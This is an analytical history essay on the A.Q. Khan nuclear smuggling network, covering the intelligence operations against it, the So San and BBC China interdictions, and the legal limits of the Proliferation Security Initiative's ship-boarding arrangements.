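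According to Stop Wapenhandel, Khan also returned to the Netherlands several times after 1975, at least once with the approval of the BVD's chief. Prosecutors said they dropped his case after his conviction was overturned in 1985 partly because they could not serve a summons on him in Pakistan. That explanation is harder to accept if any of his visits came after the conviction was overturned, because they could then have served the summons in the Netherlands.

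Surveillance revealed little. In *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation* (Broad, Sanger and Bonner, 2004), the writer Simon Henderson recalls that officials noticed Khan's surplus orders in the 1980s but could not explain them. Laufer thinks Western services completely missed Khan's change from buying to selling. James Lawler, the CIA officer who later led the operation against the network, more or less agrees. "We were very slow," he admits in NDTV's *Why Mad Dog CIA spy nicknamed ex-Pak nuclear scientist Merchant of Death*.

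Curiosity about Khan was probably only one reason for leaving him free. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan and was unwilling to impose serious sanctions on it. An arrest in 1975 might have set back Pakistan's own bomb, because Khan had not yet left with the blueprints and the list of suppliers. By 1986 it was too late for that, but an arrest might still have prevented the exports, because he had not yet made his first known sale to Iran.

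### Bait, bugs and informants

In the mid-1990s Lawler ran operations in Europe against the trade in nuclear technology, with authority to "penetrate and sabotage" the buyers' networks, according to The Tribune's *I'm going to kill that son of a b**ch*, which carries a November 2025 interview with him. He focused first on Iran and later only on Khan. In the Spyscape podcast *Special Relationships, Part 3*, he dates the start of the Khan operation to late 1997 or early 1998.

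Lawler took his method from Felix Dzerzhinsky, the first head of the Soviet secret police, who had his agents pose as counter-revolutionaries to find the real ones. Lawler's officers set up companies abroad that seemed to sell goods for weapons programmes, and waited for buyers to approach them. He told the podcast Darknet Diaries that people distrust strangers who approach them but seldom distrust someone they have approached themselves. Members of Khan's network contacted the companies within a few months. Lawler says no more than ten people at headquarters worked on the operation. He has not said what the companies sold or where they were. Such a company has to deliver something to keep its customers, which may be one reason his orders included sabotage.

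Much of the early knowledge came from GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications. Michael Smith, a journalist and former military intelligence officer who also appears in the Spyscape programme, says GCHQ's intercepts of emails and phone calls showed who was dealing with whom and who might be worth recruiting. He also says the CIA broke into places where the network kept things and planted microphones. One recording, from Casablanca, caught Khan talking to the head of Libya's nuclear programme.

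According to Smith, the committee that assesses intelligence for the British government had unconfirmed indications by April 2000 that Khan was supplying enrichment equipment to Libya. Deliveries had begun in 1997, so the services were about three years behind, even though the operation was already under way.

In a speech in February 2004, the CIA's director, George Tenet, said that American and British officers had pieced together the network's front companies, agents, finances and factories on three continents. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017), an article in the CIA's own journal that draws on Tobey's interviews with nine former American, British and IAEA officials, quotes the speech. Tenet did not explain how the officers had traced the money. He kept the work so secret that he often briefed only the president. Other American officials told Broad and colleagues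 that the CIA had penetrated SCOPE, the Malaysian factory, and that satellites had followed its last shipment to Dubai.

These accounts conflict in places. Lawler says that when Tenet showed the evidence to Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, in 2003, Musharraf threatened to kill Khan. In Tobey's version, Musharraf thanked Tenet and said he would take care of it. Lawler also gets some details outside his own work wrong, such as dating India's 1974 nuclear test to 1970 or 1971. He now writes spy novels and lectures on how he recruited people. None of this makes his description of the method unlikely, but nobody outside the two governments can check it. He expects the sensitive details to stay secret for at least 30 years.

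### The recruitment of the Tinners

The CIA's best-documented informants are the Tinners. Friedrich, the father, had dealt with Khan since the 1970s. He and his sons later admitted knowing as early as 1998 or 1999 that they were helping Libya pursue nuclear weapons. A Swiss court ruling, reported in Arms Control Wonk's *Tinner Tidbit* (2010), gave the first official confirmation that the sons had worked for the CIA. The fullest account of the arrangement comes from the family's 2012 trial, which Albright and Rietz describe from the courtroom in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*.

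On 18 June 2003 the family made a $1 million contract with Big Black River Technologies, a CIA front company. Friedrich testified that the CIA also paid them a daily rate, fees and money for special jobs. One of these jobs was selling goods to the CIA that they had made for Khan's network and could no longer deliver. Marco complained that the CIA had never fully paid for a set of special valves. The network had ordered 1,500 valves at up to 2,000 Swiss francs each, so they may have been worth up to 3 million francs. The judges found that Big Black River had credited the family with 800,000 francs between December 2003 and January 2004, possibly on top of the original $1 million.

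Khan's side had paid the Tinners far more. According to the evidence before the court, they received 25.6 million francs in all, 22.5 million of it from Tahir, the network's manager in Dubai. But by 2003 Tahir was slow to pay, and the judges concluded that the family had changed sides mainly for money and out of fear of what would happen if they refused.

When and how this began is still in dispute. Press reports said Urs worked for the CIA from 2000 or 2001. Darknet Diaries retells one such story from *Fallout*, a book by Catherine Collins and Douglas Frantz. In it, Lawler approached Urs in a hotel bar in Dubai and offered to end his legal troubles in France in return for information. The CIA paid Urs hundreds of thousands of dollars over several months and recruited his brother and father as well. It then offered the family a final million dollars if they answered questions for several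 days and let the agency copy their files. While they were at a hotel for the questioning, officers picked the locks of their office and Marco's house and copied everything they found, including a laptop hidden in a closet.

Lawler says details in the book are wrong but will not say which, and he refuses to discuss the Tinners. Friedrich told the court he alone had made the first contact, and his answers suggested this was in 2003. Swissinfo's *Lessons not yet learned in Tinner nuclear case* reports that Urs did not contradict him, although Urs had said on Swiss television that the CIA approached him. The Institute for Science and International Security (2008), Albright's research group in Washington, also thought the CIA had most likely pressured the family in 2003.

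One point in favour of Friedrich's date is that the Tinners wanted credit for their services, and a late start made those services look smaller. But both they and the CIA had little to gain from a public discussion of why an informant had gone on supplying Libya for years. Urs may well have talked to the agency for some time before the family signed anything.

The date matters because Urs supervised the work at SCOPE. If he was already an informant in 2001, the CIA had an informant in the factory from the start and let at least three shipments of centrifuge parts leave before it stopped the last one. If he joined in mid-2003, he could have helped only with the end of the operation. In Arms Control Wonk's *Tinner Talks* (2009), he takes credit for tipping off American intelligence about the cargo on the BBC China. Smith credits an MI6 agent inside the network. Both accounts may be right, since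 an informant would not normally know about other informants.

Urs also said that he had sabotaged equipment. Lawler too describes technical sabotage, using methods that the CIA tested with American national laboratories. The New York Times reported in 2008 that such laboratories had modified vacuum pumps for export to Iran and Libya. Later accounts tend to conflate these claims. In the Institute for Science and International Security's *Eli Lake's New Report and the Inadvertent Conflation of Sources*, Albright objected that a magazine had wrongly presented him as connecting the pumps with the Tinners. It is difficult to say how much harm the sabotage did, because the network also sold plenty of poor equipment that had not been sabotaged, and a buyer with a broken centrifuge could not easily have told why it failed.

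According to Albright's institute, the Tinners apparently did not tell the CIA that they had designs for nuclear weapons. The judges doubted that the Tinners' help had contributed much to breaking up the network, because the Tinners would not describe it in court. Their silence is weak evidence that they contributed little, since the United States gave the court no legal assistance and the Tinners may have had reasons not to discuss work they had really done.

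### The case for waiting and what it cost

Critics have said that the CIA waited too long. Tenet answered in his memoirs that an agency has to resist acting on its first piece of evidence. It should follow the links until it can remove a network "root and branch", because a network that loses only its top will grow back. Tobey adds that the early information on Khan was hints and circumstantial evidence. Only Pakistan's government could stop Khan at home, where he was a national hero, and Musharraf was wary of crossing him even with good evidence.

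Events in 2001 support Tenet. That March, Pakistan forced Khan out of his laboratory, and Musharraf later said that suspicions about Khan's nuclear dealings had been a critical reason. The network carried on after his removal. Tahir, who had met SCOPE's managers in February, signed the contract for the centrifuge parts in December, and Libya received the bomb design at about the same time or shortly afterwards. But nobody had acted against Tahir, the Dubai companies or the European suppliers, so the episode does not show that a wider operation in 2001 would have failed.

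The case against waiting is that the customers kept receiving goods. Tobey acknowledges that the CIA gathered information "even at the risk of proliferation", but says the agency tried to limit the risk by watching Khan so closely that he could do little harm. This worked better with some customers than with others.

Iran's known deliveries mostly came before the CIA's operation began in 1997 or 1998. They are better blamed on the earlier decision to leave Khan free, made when the services did not realise he was selling anything. North Korea is a clearer failure, because it received two dozen centrifuges around 2000, despite the operation's close watch on Khan, and never gave them back. Lawler says other parts of American intelligence dealt with North Korea, where access was much harder.

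Libya received the most during these years, but the hardware did little damage because Libya could not use it and gave it up after 2003. The most dangerous item was the bomb design, because it was easy to copy. Its discovery startled investigators, according to Broad and colleagues. If the CIA really did not know that Libya had the design, the agency was weighing the risk of waiting without taking it into account.

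Secrecy also had drawbacks. In the spring of 2003 the State Department imposed sanctions on Khan's laboratory over missile deals but said it lacked the evidence to impose them over nuclear deals. Its officials may have been protecting the operation, or the CIA may not have told them enough. The CIA also worked in Switzerland without telling the Swiss. Swissinfo reports that Albright and his colleague Paul Brannan thought the CIA probably saw no alternative, because Swiss domestic intelligence was badly prepared to help. Albright and Rietz later argued that diplomats and senior law-enforcement officials should also have to approve such operations.

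Between arresting everyone and letting everything through, the intelligence services had other options, such as sabotage and stopping individual cargoes. In April 2003 German authorities intercepted a ship in the Suez Canal carrying aluminium tubes for North Korea, apparently meant as casings for P-2 centrifuges. Khan's traders either did not hear about it or were not deterred, since the last shipment still left Malaysia that August. The services might therefore have been able to seize a few cargoes earlier without frightening the whole network into hiding, though each seizure would have put informants at greater risk.

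Waiting also did not eliminate the whole network. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said in February 2004 that investigators had not yet seen the full picture. Another container of P-2 parts reached Libya the following month, and the Libyans warned that more might be on the way. According to *Fallout*, the Tinners' files showed that a large amount of centrifuge equipment had disappeared from shipments, perhaps to an unidentified fourth customer.

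Lawler maintains that the ideal period for stopping Khan lasted a few months, and that the CIA acted within it. By the autumn of 2003 the agency had the Tinners under contract and a cargo it could seize, and the Libyan government had already begun secret talks. Acting in 2000, on an unconfirmed report, would have been much harder. The delay was tolerable largely because Libya was so slow to assemble what it had bought. A customer with Iran's engineers could have done much more with three years of deliveries.

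## The So San boarding and the rules of the Proliferation Security Initiative

Knowing where a cargo is does not give a government the right to seize it. In December 2002, while the CIA was watching Khan's network, American intelligence tracked the So San, a freighter from North Korea. Spanish forces boarded it and found missiles, but two days later the United States let the ship deliver them. The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) was largely a response to that embarrassment.

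### The So San, December 2002

The Spanish frigate Navarra stopped the So San on 9 December, about 600 miles off the Horn of Africa according to Whitaker's *The 'So San' affair* (2002). StrategyPage's *Potential Hot Spots* (2002) describes three bursts of machine-gun fire, then sharpshooters cutting the cables on the ship's mast so that a helicopter could land marines on deck. The manifest listed 40,000 sacks of cement. Under the sacks, the marines found 15 Scud missiles with conventional warheads, and containers of nitric acid for rocket fuel. Spain handed the ship over to the Americans, who started escorting it towards their base at Diego Garcia. Yemen then protested that it had ordered the missiles, and the United States released the ship on 11 December.

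The boarding was lawful under the right of visit in the law of the sea. On the high seas, normally only a ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, has authority over it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) makes a few exceptions, including one for a ship that a warship reasonably suspects of having no nationality. A State Department spokesman quoted in Kerr's *U.S. Stops Then Releases Shipment of N. Korean missiles* said the So San flew no flag and that its name and marks of nationality were obscured. A Congressional Research Service briefing, *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018), adds that North Korea's registry contained no ship of that name. *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (Ahlström 2005), a legal study for the Stockholm institute SIPRI, says the ship was registered in Cambodia, though sources differ on whether it was flying the Cambodian flag.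 The boarding was lawful even if the ship was Cambodian, because the right of visit depends on reasonable suspicion at the time of boarding.

The right of visit lets a warship check a ship's identity but gives it no right to seize the cargo. To seize the missiles, Spain or the United States needed a law that the shipment had broken and the authority to enforce it on that ship. The White House said it had "no clear authority to seize the shipment". The Carnegie Endowment pointed out on the day of the release that no international treaty bans missile sales, that neither North Korea nor Yemen had signed any agreement against such sales, and that the United States sells missiles too. The UN Security Council did not prohibit North Korea's missile exports until 2006.

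Spanish officials apparently thought the false manifest was reason enough to hold the ship, and in a port it might have been. In 1999 Indian officials found undeclared missile parts on another North Korean freighter, the Ku Wol San, at an Indian port and confiscated them. They later said they would have released the parts if the cargo had been properly declared. But India was enforcing its own rules in its own port, and Spain had no such power 600 miles at sea.

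Rivkin and Casey, writing in National Review (2003), questioned the White House's reading that the law offered no basis for seizure. Ahlström notes that legal experts rejected one possible basis, the rules on contraband, because these apply only in wartime. The decision to release the shipment was probably easier politically because Yemen was helping the United States against al-Qaeda and reportedly promised not to pass the missiles on or buy any more from North Korea.

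### From Kraków to Paris

On 10 December, the day before the release, the White House had published a strategy that described interdiction, the stopping and seizing of shipments, as critical to combating weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical and biological weapons). President George W. Bush announced the PSI in a speech in Kraków on 31 May 2003. He said that when such weapons are in transit "we must have the means and authority to seize them", and that the United States and its allies were working on new agreements to search ships and planes. The American government therefore accepted at this stage that it lacked this authority.

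Ten countries joined the United States at the start: Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Spain. In Madrid in June they agreed to examine what their existing laws allowed. In Brisbane in July they discussed practical measures and planned joint exercises, but promised to act within existing law. They issued the Statement of Interdiction Principles in Paris on 4 September.

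Ahlström sees a shift during these months from changing the law to using existing law. John Bolton, the American under secretary of state in charge of the initiative, was content with this. In Arms Control Today's *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, based on an interview with him that November, he said participants had "plenty of authority" and that most seizures would happen on national territory, where governments' powers are strongest.

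### The principles one by one

The Statement contains four principles, the last of which has six parts. Countries that endorse it commit themselves to the following:

1. To take effective measures, alone or with others, to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, the means of delivering them and related materials if the sender or the buyer is a government, group or person "of proliferation concern". The countries involved in an operation decide who these are.
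2. To exchange information quickly, keep other countries' secrets, set aside resources for interdiction and coordinate their efforts.
3. To review their own laws and strengthen them where necessary, and to work to strengthen international law.
4. To take specific action, as far as their own laws and international law allow:
   - (a) not to transport such cargo, and not to let anyone under their jurisdiction do so;
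   - (b) to board and search suspect ships flying their own flag, on their own initiative or at another country's reasoned request, and to seize the cargo;
   - (c) to "seriously consider" letting other countries board and search those ships and seize the cargo;
   - (d) to stop suspect ships in their ports and coastal waters, and to make ships accept a search as a condition of entering port;
   - (e) to make suspect aircraft land for inspection, or refuse to let them fly over;
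   - (f) to inspect suspect cargo that passes through their ports and airfields on its way elsewhere, and to seize it.

Most of these commitments are weaker than they look. A country that finds gaps in its laws has promised only to work on them. The ban on transport in (a) is hard to turn into national law because the Statement does not define "related materials". Ahlström suggests using the export-control lists, but those lists identify goods that need a licence, and many of those goods are legal to ship. The commitment in (b) gives flag states no powers they did not already have. The So San was on the high seas, where the Statement gives participants no right to stop another country's ship without consent.

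Part (f) would have mattered most to Khan's network, because most of Libya's equipment passed through Dubai. It requires only a port authority willing to inspect cargo, without any new power over foreign ships.

### Boarding agreements and the clauses on silence

Under part (c), states promise only to seriously consider boarding requests, so the United States negotiated faster procedures with individual flag states. It started with "flags of convenience", countries where many foreign owners register their ships for low taxes and light regulation. Liberia signed in February 2004, followed by Panama and then, in August, the Marshall Islands. Panama had more ships under its flag than any other country, according to Bush's *Statement on the Panama-United States Proliferation Security Initiative Ship-Boarding Agreement* (2004). By 2010 Croatia, Cyprus, Belize, Malta, Mongolia, the Bahamas, Antigua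 and Barbuda, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had also signed. The United States modeled the agreements on earlier ones against drug smuggling, according to the U.S. State Department's *Ship Boarding Agreements*.

The procedure is much the same in each agreement. An American officer who suspects a ship gives the flag state the ship's name, position and route and the reason for suspicion, and asks it to confirm the ship's nationality. The flag state may then search the ship itself, let the Americans search it, join them in the search or refuse. It has the same right to ask about American ships. The agreements cover only commercial ships, and these procedures apply only outside territorial waters.

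A flag state that doesn't answer a boarding request in time may be taken to have agreed. The Arms Control Association gives the limit as two hours for Liberia and Panama, and the Congressional Research Service describes two hours as typical. But the details vary, as the U.S. State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* (2004) and its counterparts with Belize (2005) and the Bahamas (2008) show.

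| Flag state | Time limit | If it does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia, Panama | Two hours after it acknowledges the request | Silence counts as consent |
| Marshall Islands | Four hours after it acknowledges the request | The Americans may board, check documents, question people and search |
| Belize | Two hours after it acknowledges the request, but it may ask for more time | The Americans must first try to make contact. If they cannot, they may board to check nationality, and may search once satisfied that the ship is from Belize |
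| Bahamas | Two hours after the request, to confirm or deny nationality | The agreement has no clause treating silence as consent |

In the Marshall Islands and Belize agreements, the response period begins only when the flag state acknowledges the boarding request. The Marshall Islands must do so immediately and Belize within two hours, but neither agreement covers what happens if they don't. An official could therefore delay a boarding by ignoring the request, though this would break the agreement.

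More importantly, if a flag state does not reply to a boarding request, the United States may search the ship but not confiscate its cargo. The Marshall Islands keeps the first right to decide what happens to the ship, crew and cargo, although it may let the United States take over. The agreements make boarding easier, which had not been the problem with the So San, and leave the decision about seizure to the flag state. They are still useful, because a small registry country is unlikely to insist on delivering centrifuge parts once someone has found them.

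David Osler of the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List told the Taipei Times (2004) that the US Navy would go on boarding ships when it wanted to, but that the agreement with Liberia now made this legal for Liberian ships. allAfrica's *Liberia's Blue Economy Receives Boost With Shiprider Agreement* reports that Liberia went further in 2026, with a new arrangement that lets officials of each country sail on the other's vessels in joint operations against smuggling, piracy and illegal fishing.

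### A suspect ship from port to port

Suppose a freighter registered in the Marshall Islands loads centrifuge parts, listed on its manifest as pump components, and sails for a country secretly building a nuclear bomb. An American warship is following it.

Local officials have almost complete authority in the port of loading. They can open the containers and hold the goods for a false declaration or a missing export licence. After the ship leaves port, the state may still enforce its laws on it while it is in the state's territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast.

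The ship then passes through a second country's territorial sea without stopping. It has a right of innocent passage there, and the coastal state may not stop it merely because of what it carries. The Convention lists the activities that make a passage no longer innocent, and carrying weapons parts for use against someone else is not among them. The United States agreed with the Soviet Union in 1989 that the list was complete and that a ship's cargo made no difference. The coastal state may enforce its customs rules in the contiguous zone, between 12 and 24 miles out, but only to prevent or punish offences in its own territory or territorial sea, and a ship that is just passing has committed none.

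Farther out, the coastal state has rights over fish and minerals for up to 200 miles, but the rules of the high seas govern stopping this ship. The Americans need the consent of the Marshall Islands. If its officials acknowledge the request at noon and then say nothing, the warship may send a boarding party at four o'clock. By then a freighter doing 15 knots has travelled 60 nautical miles. If it has entered a third country's territorial sea, the Americans can no longer use the agreement's procedure and must ask that country for help. If the boarding party finds the parts, it has to wait for instructions from the Marshall Islands. If the ship had flown the flag of a hostile government, the Americans would have had to let it sail on unless they had another legal ground for stopping it, such as a Security Council resolution.

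If the freighter calls at another port on the way, officials there regain the power to search it. Whether they can also confiscate the parts depends on their national law. India's comments on the Ku Wol San suggest that carrying declared military goods through a port may not break any law. The owner can also agree to send the ship to a friendly port, as the German owner of the BBC China did in October 2003. The authorities at the final port are the customer, so they will not interfere.

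None of this works against government ships and aircraft, which have immunity. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a Pakistani military transport plane that reportedly collected missile parts in North Korea in the summer of 2002. Under the PSI, participants could not have seized its cargo, only refused to let it cross their airspace.

### Resolution 1540 and the 2005 protocol

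The port stages in this example depend on countries having suitable laws, and in 2003 many did not. In September of that year Bush asked the UN to make proliferation a crime everywhere. After seven months of negotiation, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004. Because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the resolution binds all member states, including those that never joined the PSI. They must outlaw trade in these weapons by private groups and individuals, control related materials in production, storage and transport, and maintain effective controls at their borders and on exports and transshipment. The resolution addresses the legal gap that Khan's brokers had used, though a government can pass such laws without enforcing them.

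The resolution is much weaker on ships. The American draft called on states to interdict shipments where necessary. China objected, and the final text calls for "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking", consistent with international law. Ahlström concludes that it creates no new authority to stop ships. The Council later went further on North Korea. Resolution 1874, adopted in 2009 after a North Korean nuclear test, set out procedures for inspecting and seizing weapons cargo on its way to or from the country.

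The other binding measure was a protocol that governments adopted in October 2005 to the SUA Convention, a 1988 treaty on crimes against the safety of shipping. Countries that join the protocol must make it a crime to transport weapons of mass destruction and related materials by sea, with an exemption for legitimate nuclear trade under the NPT. The protocol also provides for boarding suspect ships, again with the flag state's consent. In his message to the U.S. Senate, the president recommended it as a way to promote the PSI's aims.

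A country that joins the protocol has a crime to prosecute when a search finds banned cargo. Nobody had such a crime to prosecute after the So San search. But the protocol binds only the countries that join it, and North Korea and its customers had little reason to join.

### The objections on legality

On the day the principles came out, China's foreign ministry said that many countries doubted the initiative's legality and effectiveness. The ministry was concerned that participants might stop ships in ways international law did not authorise. Russia had similar doubts but joined in May 2004, saying the PSI's actions should be compatible with international law.

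Indonesia was protective of its sovereignty at sea. In the spring of 2004 the United States proposed, as an extension of the PSI, that American special forces help police the Malacca Strait, one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. Indonesia and Malaysia, which lie on either side of the strait, refused. India, which attended PSI exercises as an observer but had not joined by 2018, was cautious for a different reason. It has nuclear weapons and is outside the NPT, and the initiative's participants decide for themselves whose weapons are a concern. Bolton called shipments to India, Pakistan and Israel a secondary matter, which left open the possibility of intercepting them.

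The usual reply that the PSI creates no new powers is largely correct. The Statement limits the specific actions to what national and international law permit, and Ahlström finds that on the whole it complies with the law of the sea. He makes an exception for part (d), since a country that stopped a passing ship in its territorial sea just because of its cargo could violate the right of innocent passage. He also notes that the Statement refers to "relevant" international law, which outsiders could read as letting participants choose which law applies.

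Critics also worried that the United States might later claim a right of pre-emptive self-defence. Byers (2003), in *Policing the Seas and Skies*, warned that including such a right would risk greater international instability. When France cited self-defence to justify searching ships for arms bound for Algeria in the 1950s and 1960s, the flag states protested strongly. The Statement does not include a right of pre-emptive self-defence.

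But the reply also implies that the PSI did not fix the problem that prompted it. If the PSI adds no powers, another ship carrying legally sold missiles would have had to be released as well. The Congressional Research Service accepts that the result might have been the same if the PSI had existed in 2002. The United States had its own reasons not to push for a general right to seize dangerous cargo. Other countries could have used such a right against American arms shipments, and American military leaders told the Senate in 2007 that freedom of navigation was essential to moving their forces around the world.

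### An activity or an institution

American officials often described the PSI as "an activity, not an organization". It has no secretariat or budget of its own. A group of experts from about 20 participating countries plans exercises and discusses problems, and each country pays for what it does.

The main advantage of informality was speed. The participants agreed on their principles 96 days after the Kraków speech, because they did not have to negotiate a treaty or ask their parliaments to ratify one. The SUA protocol was adopted only in October 2005, and the US Senate did not approve it until September 2008. Informality also let countries help with one operation without committing themselves to the next, and made it easier to keep operations secret. Bolton argued that publicity could harm the initiative, presumably because smugglers could learn which countries and routes to avoid.

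Critics replied that a voluntary arrangement might fade when governments lost interest, and that nobody could measure its results if participants kept their seizures secret. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, called for clearer responsibilities and for indicators of success. Senator Richard Lugar complained that there was no coordinated effort to improve partner countries' capabilities. Ahlström wanted a more inclusive process that dealt directly with the Law of the Sea Convention, as governments had done for piracy and the slave trade.

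The informal arrangement seems adequate for stopping a particular ship, because the power to act belongs to flag states and port states, and a secretariat could not board a ship without their consent. Lugar's complaint is harder to answer. Rich countries can pay for their own inspectors and exercises, but many smuggling routes run through places with few trained customs officers, and a permanent office with a budget could have helped to train more.

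## The seizure of centrifuge parts from the BBC China

Ten months after the So San was stopped, American and British intelligence officers were tracking another suspect cargo, on a German-owned freighter called the BBC China. The ship's owner agreed to send it to the Italian port of Taranto, so no marines boarded it. Officials at the port removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. The Bush administration later called this an early success for the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), but some of its former officials disagreed.

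### From Singapore to Dubai

The parts were made from 300 tonnes of aluminium bars and tubes. On the advice of Urs Tinner, SCOPE, the Malaysian factory that worked for Khan's network, bought the metal from Bikar Metal in Singapore, the subsidiary of a German company. According to the Inspector General of Police, it was of grades 6061 and 6082, which are ordinary engineering alloys. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list covers aluminium bars and tubes only if the alloy can reach a tensile strength of 460 megapascals, and these two reach little more than 300. So Bikar needed no licence to sell them, and nobody at SCOPE found the purchase odd.

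Tahir had first planned to make the components in Turkey with the engineer Gunas Jireh. In 2001 he instead offered the work to SCOPE, presenting it as an oil and gas order. SCOPE's predecessor had no production facility, so the company set one up that year in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur. Tinner installed computer-controlled lathes and other machines from Britain and France. The police report gives the number of component types as 14 in one passage and 12 in another.

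The police do not say how many centrifuges the one-off $3.4 million order covered, but the weight of the metal gives a clue. The 300 tonnes works out to 30 kilograms a machine if it was for all 10,000 P-2s that Libya had ordered, or 136 kilograms if it was only for the 2,208 machines for which the BBC China carried casings. A P-2 is only about a metre tall, so 30 kilograms seems much more likely for the casing and fittings, including the metal the lathes cut away. SCOPE was therefore probably making its share of the parts for the entire plant, at about $340 a machine.

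All four of SCOPE's shipments went to a Dubai firm called Aryash Trading Company. The police found a delivery note dated 1 August 2002, four months before the first of these shipments. It was addressed to Gulf Technical Industries, a Dubai company that Peter Griffin is believed to have once owned, but Tinner had the goods redirected to another firm, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory. The note may be for an extra shipment, or the year may be a typing error, since the last of the four shipments left in August 2003.

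The police found no document showing that SCOPE had sent anything to Libya. Only Tahir and Tinner are said to have known about the arrangements for shipping the parts onward. Tahir shipped the containers from Dubai, and the ship's manifest listed their contents as "used machine parts". The parts were new and still in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. The logo is better evidence of SCOPE's innocence than its managers' statements, because a company that knew it was making contraband would be unlikely to leave its name on the boxes.

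### The diversion to Taranto

American officials said the intelligence services discovered the cargo in late September, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand*. Satellites had reportedly already followed SCOPE's last shipment to Dubai, so the services presumably learned in September which ship the parts were on.

The ship had passed through the Suez Canal and was heading for Tripoli when it changed course. DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* (2004) identifies the owner as BBC Chartering and Logistic of Hamburg, which officials described as extremely cooperative. It also reports that an American warship escorted the vessel to port. Tobey dates the ship's arrival to 3 October, while the Malaysian police and RUSI give 4 October. It may have docked on the 3rd and unloaded on the 4th.

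According to Tobey, Germany consented as the country where the ship's owner was based, and Italy as the country where officials would inspect the cargo. He and RUSI both call the ship German-flagged, but its port of registry was in Antigua and Barbuda. Germany therefore could not have authorized another country's navy to board it at sea, but no authorization was needed because the owner had agreed to divert the ship.

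In Taranto, the false manifest gave Italian officials a good reason to hold the containers. If the ship's owner had refused to cooperate, the Americans would have had to ask Antigua and Barbuda, where the ship was registered, for permission to board. The United States did not yet have a boarding agreement with Antigua and Barbuda, and the ship was only a few days from Tripoli.

According to one account that RUSI repeats, American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted. American military trucks then took the five 40-foot containers to a guarded warehouse nearby, and the ship was allowed to leave.

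The governments kept the seizure quiet for almost three months. The CIA and MI6 told the Malaysian police about it on 10 November, and SCOPE's staff did not know about it until then. The public found out on 31 December, when the Wall Street Journal published the story and the State Department confirmed it.

IAEA officials believed that Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had told the Americans about the cargo to show good faith, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UK, US agents let nuclear parts slip past to Libya* (2004). This is difficult to reconcile with Tobey's account, in which a British intelligence officer confronted the Libyans with the seizure on 7 October and they blamed the shipment on people who had known nothing of Libya's secret talks with Britain and the United States.

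### What the containers held

The Malaysian police listed nine kinds of centrifuge part. The part numbers run up to 77, which is consistent with a machine that has about a hundred different parts.

| Part | Part number | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Casing | 4 | 2,208 |
| Molecular pump | 5 | 2,208 |
| Top spacer | 6 | 608 |
| Positioner | 8 | 10,549 |
| Top end | 9 | 1,680 |
| Crash ring | 12 | 2,208 |
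| Stationary tube | 59 | 1,056 |
| Clamp holder | 73 | 400 |
| Flange | 77 | 4,525 |
| **Total** | | **25,442** |

The molecular pump, a grooved sleeve near the top of the rotor, drives stray gas out of the space around the rotor. The crash ring presumably protects the casing if a rotor breaks. The equal numbers of casings, molecular pumps and crash rings suggest one of each per machine. The containers therefore held casings for about a fifth of the 10,000 centrifuges Libya had ordered. With all the other parts, 2,208 P-2s could have made enough highly enriched uranium for a little over two bombs a year.

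The other quantities match less closely. The shipment held only 608 top spacers and 400 clamp holders, so it did not contain complete sets of SCOPE's parts. It was the last of the factory's four shipments and may have supplied parts that the earlier ones lacked. If SCOPE's order covered all 10,000 machines, the first three shipments had already carried almost four fifths of the casings.

The containers lacked the most important centrifuge parts. They held no rotors, which SCOPE had neither the equipment nor the knowledge to make, and the list also contains no bearings, magnets or motors. No rotors for the order had reached Libya by any other route.

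The network may have intended the Libyans to make the rotors themselves. Tobey reports that the Americans and British later removed 38 tonnes of maraging steel from Libya, along with flow-forming machines, which can shape metal into thin-walled tubes. That is 3.8 kilograms of steel for each of 10,000 rotors, probably enough for tubes of that size. But Tradefin's engineers, who were more experienced than the Libyans, had already given up on making the rotors.

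American officials told HeraldNet that the cargo was worth tens of millions of dollars. SCOPE had charged only $3.4 million for all four shipments, so the officials were either exaggerating or counting what Libya had paid the network. The material loss was modest, because another workshop with the same drawings could have replaced the parts. The seizure mattered more as evidence that American and British negotiators could show to Pakistan's government and Khan's Libyan customers.

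### Why inspectors needed intelligence first

The Malaysian specialists understandably could not identify the parts from photographs. Their licensing board wrote that the parts could fit many industrial or household devices, and that nobody could tell their purpose without seeing much more of the assembly.

Photographs are a poor substitute for the parts themselves, since someone with the P-2 drawings could have measured a casing and compared the dimensions. But very few people outside the network had those drawings, and none of them were customs inspectors.

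Even careful random inspections would have achieved little. An official who opened one of the boxes in Dubai would have found well-made aluminium rings and tubes from a genuine engineering company. The network had divided the work among so many suppliers that no single shipment looked like a centrifuge. To see what the parts were for, an inspector needed to know about the Libyan buyer and the other suppliers, which the intelligence services had spent years finding out.

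A better control list would not have solved this problem, because a company that believes it is making oilfield equipment will not report a nuclear export. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's list already included centrifuge casings and molecular pumps, but Malaysia was outside the group and its own nuclear law did not cover them. The Additional Protocol, which Malaysia had not signed at the time, also lists both parts. The police were therefore wrong to argue that SCOPE would not have broken the protocol because it had made only basic components and not complete centrifuges.

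### What got through

One container of P-2 parts got past the officials in Taranto and reached Libya in March 2004. The IAEA reported that May that it had "escaped the attention of the State authorities" that seized the ship. Libya told the agency about the container, which soon left the country.

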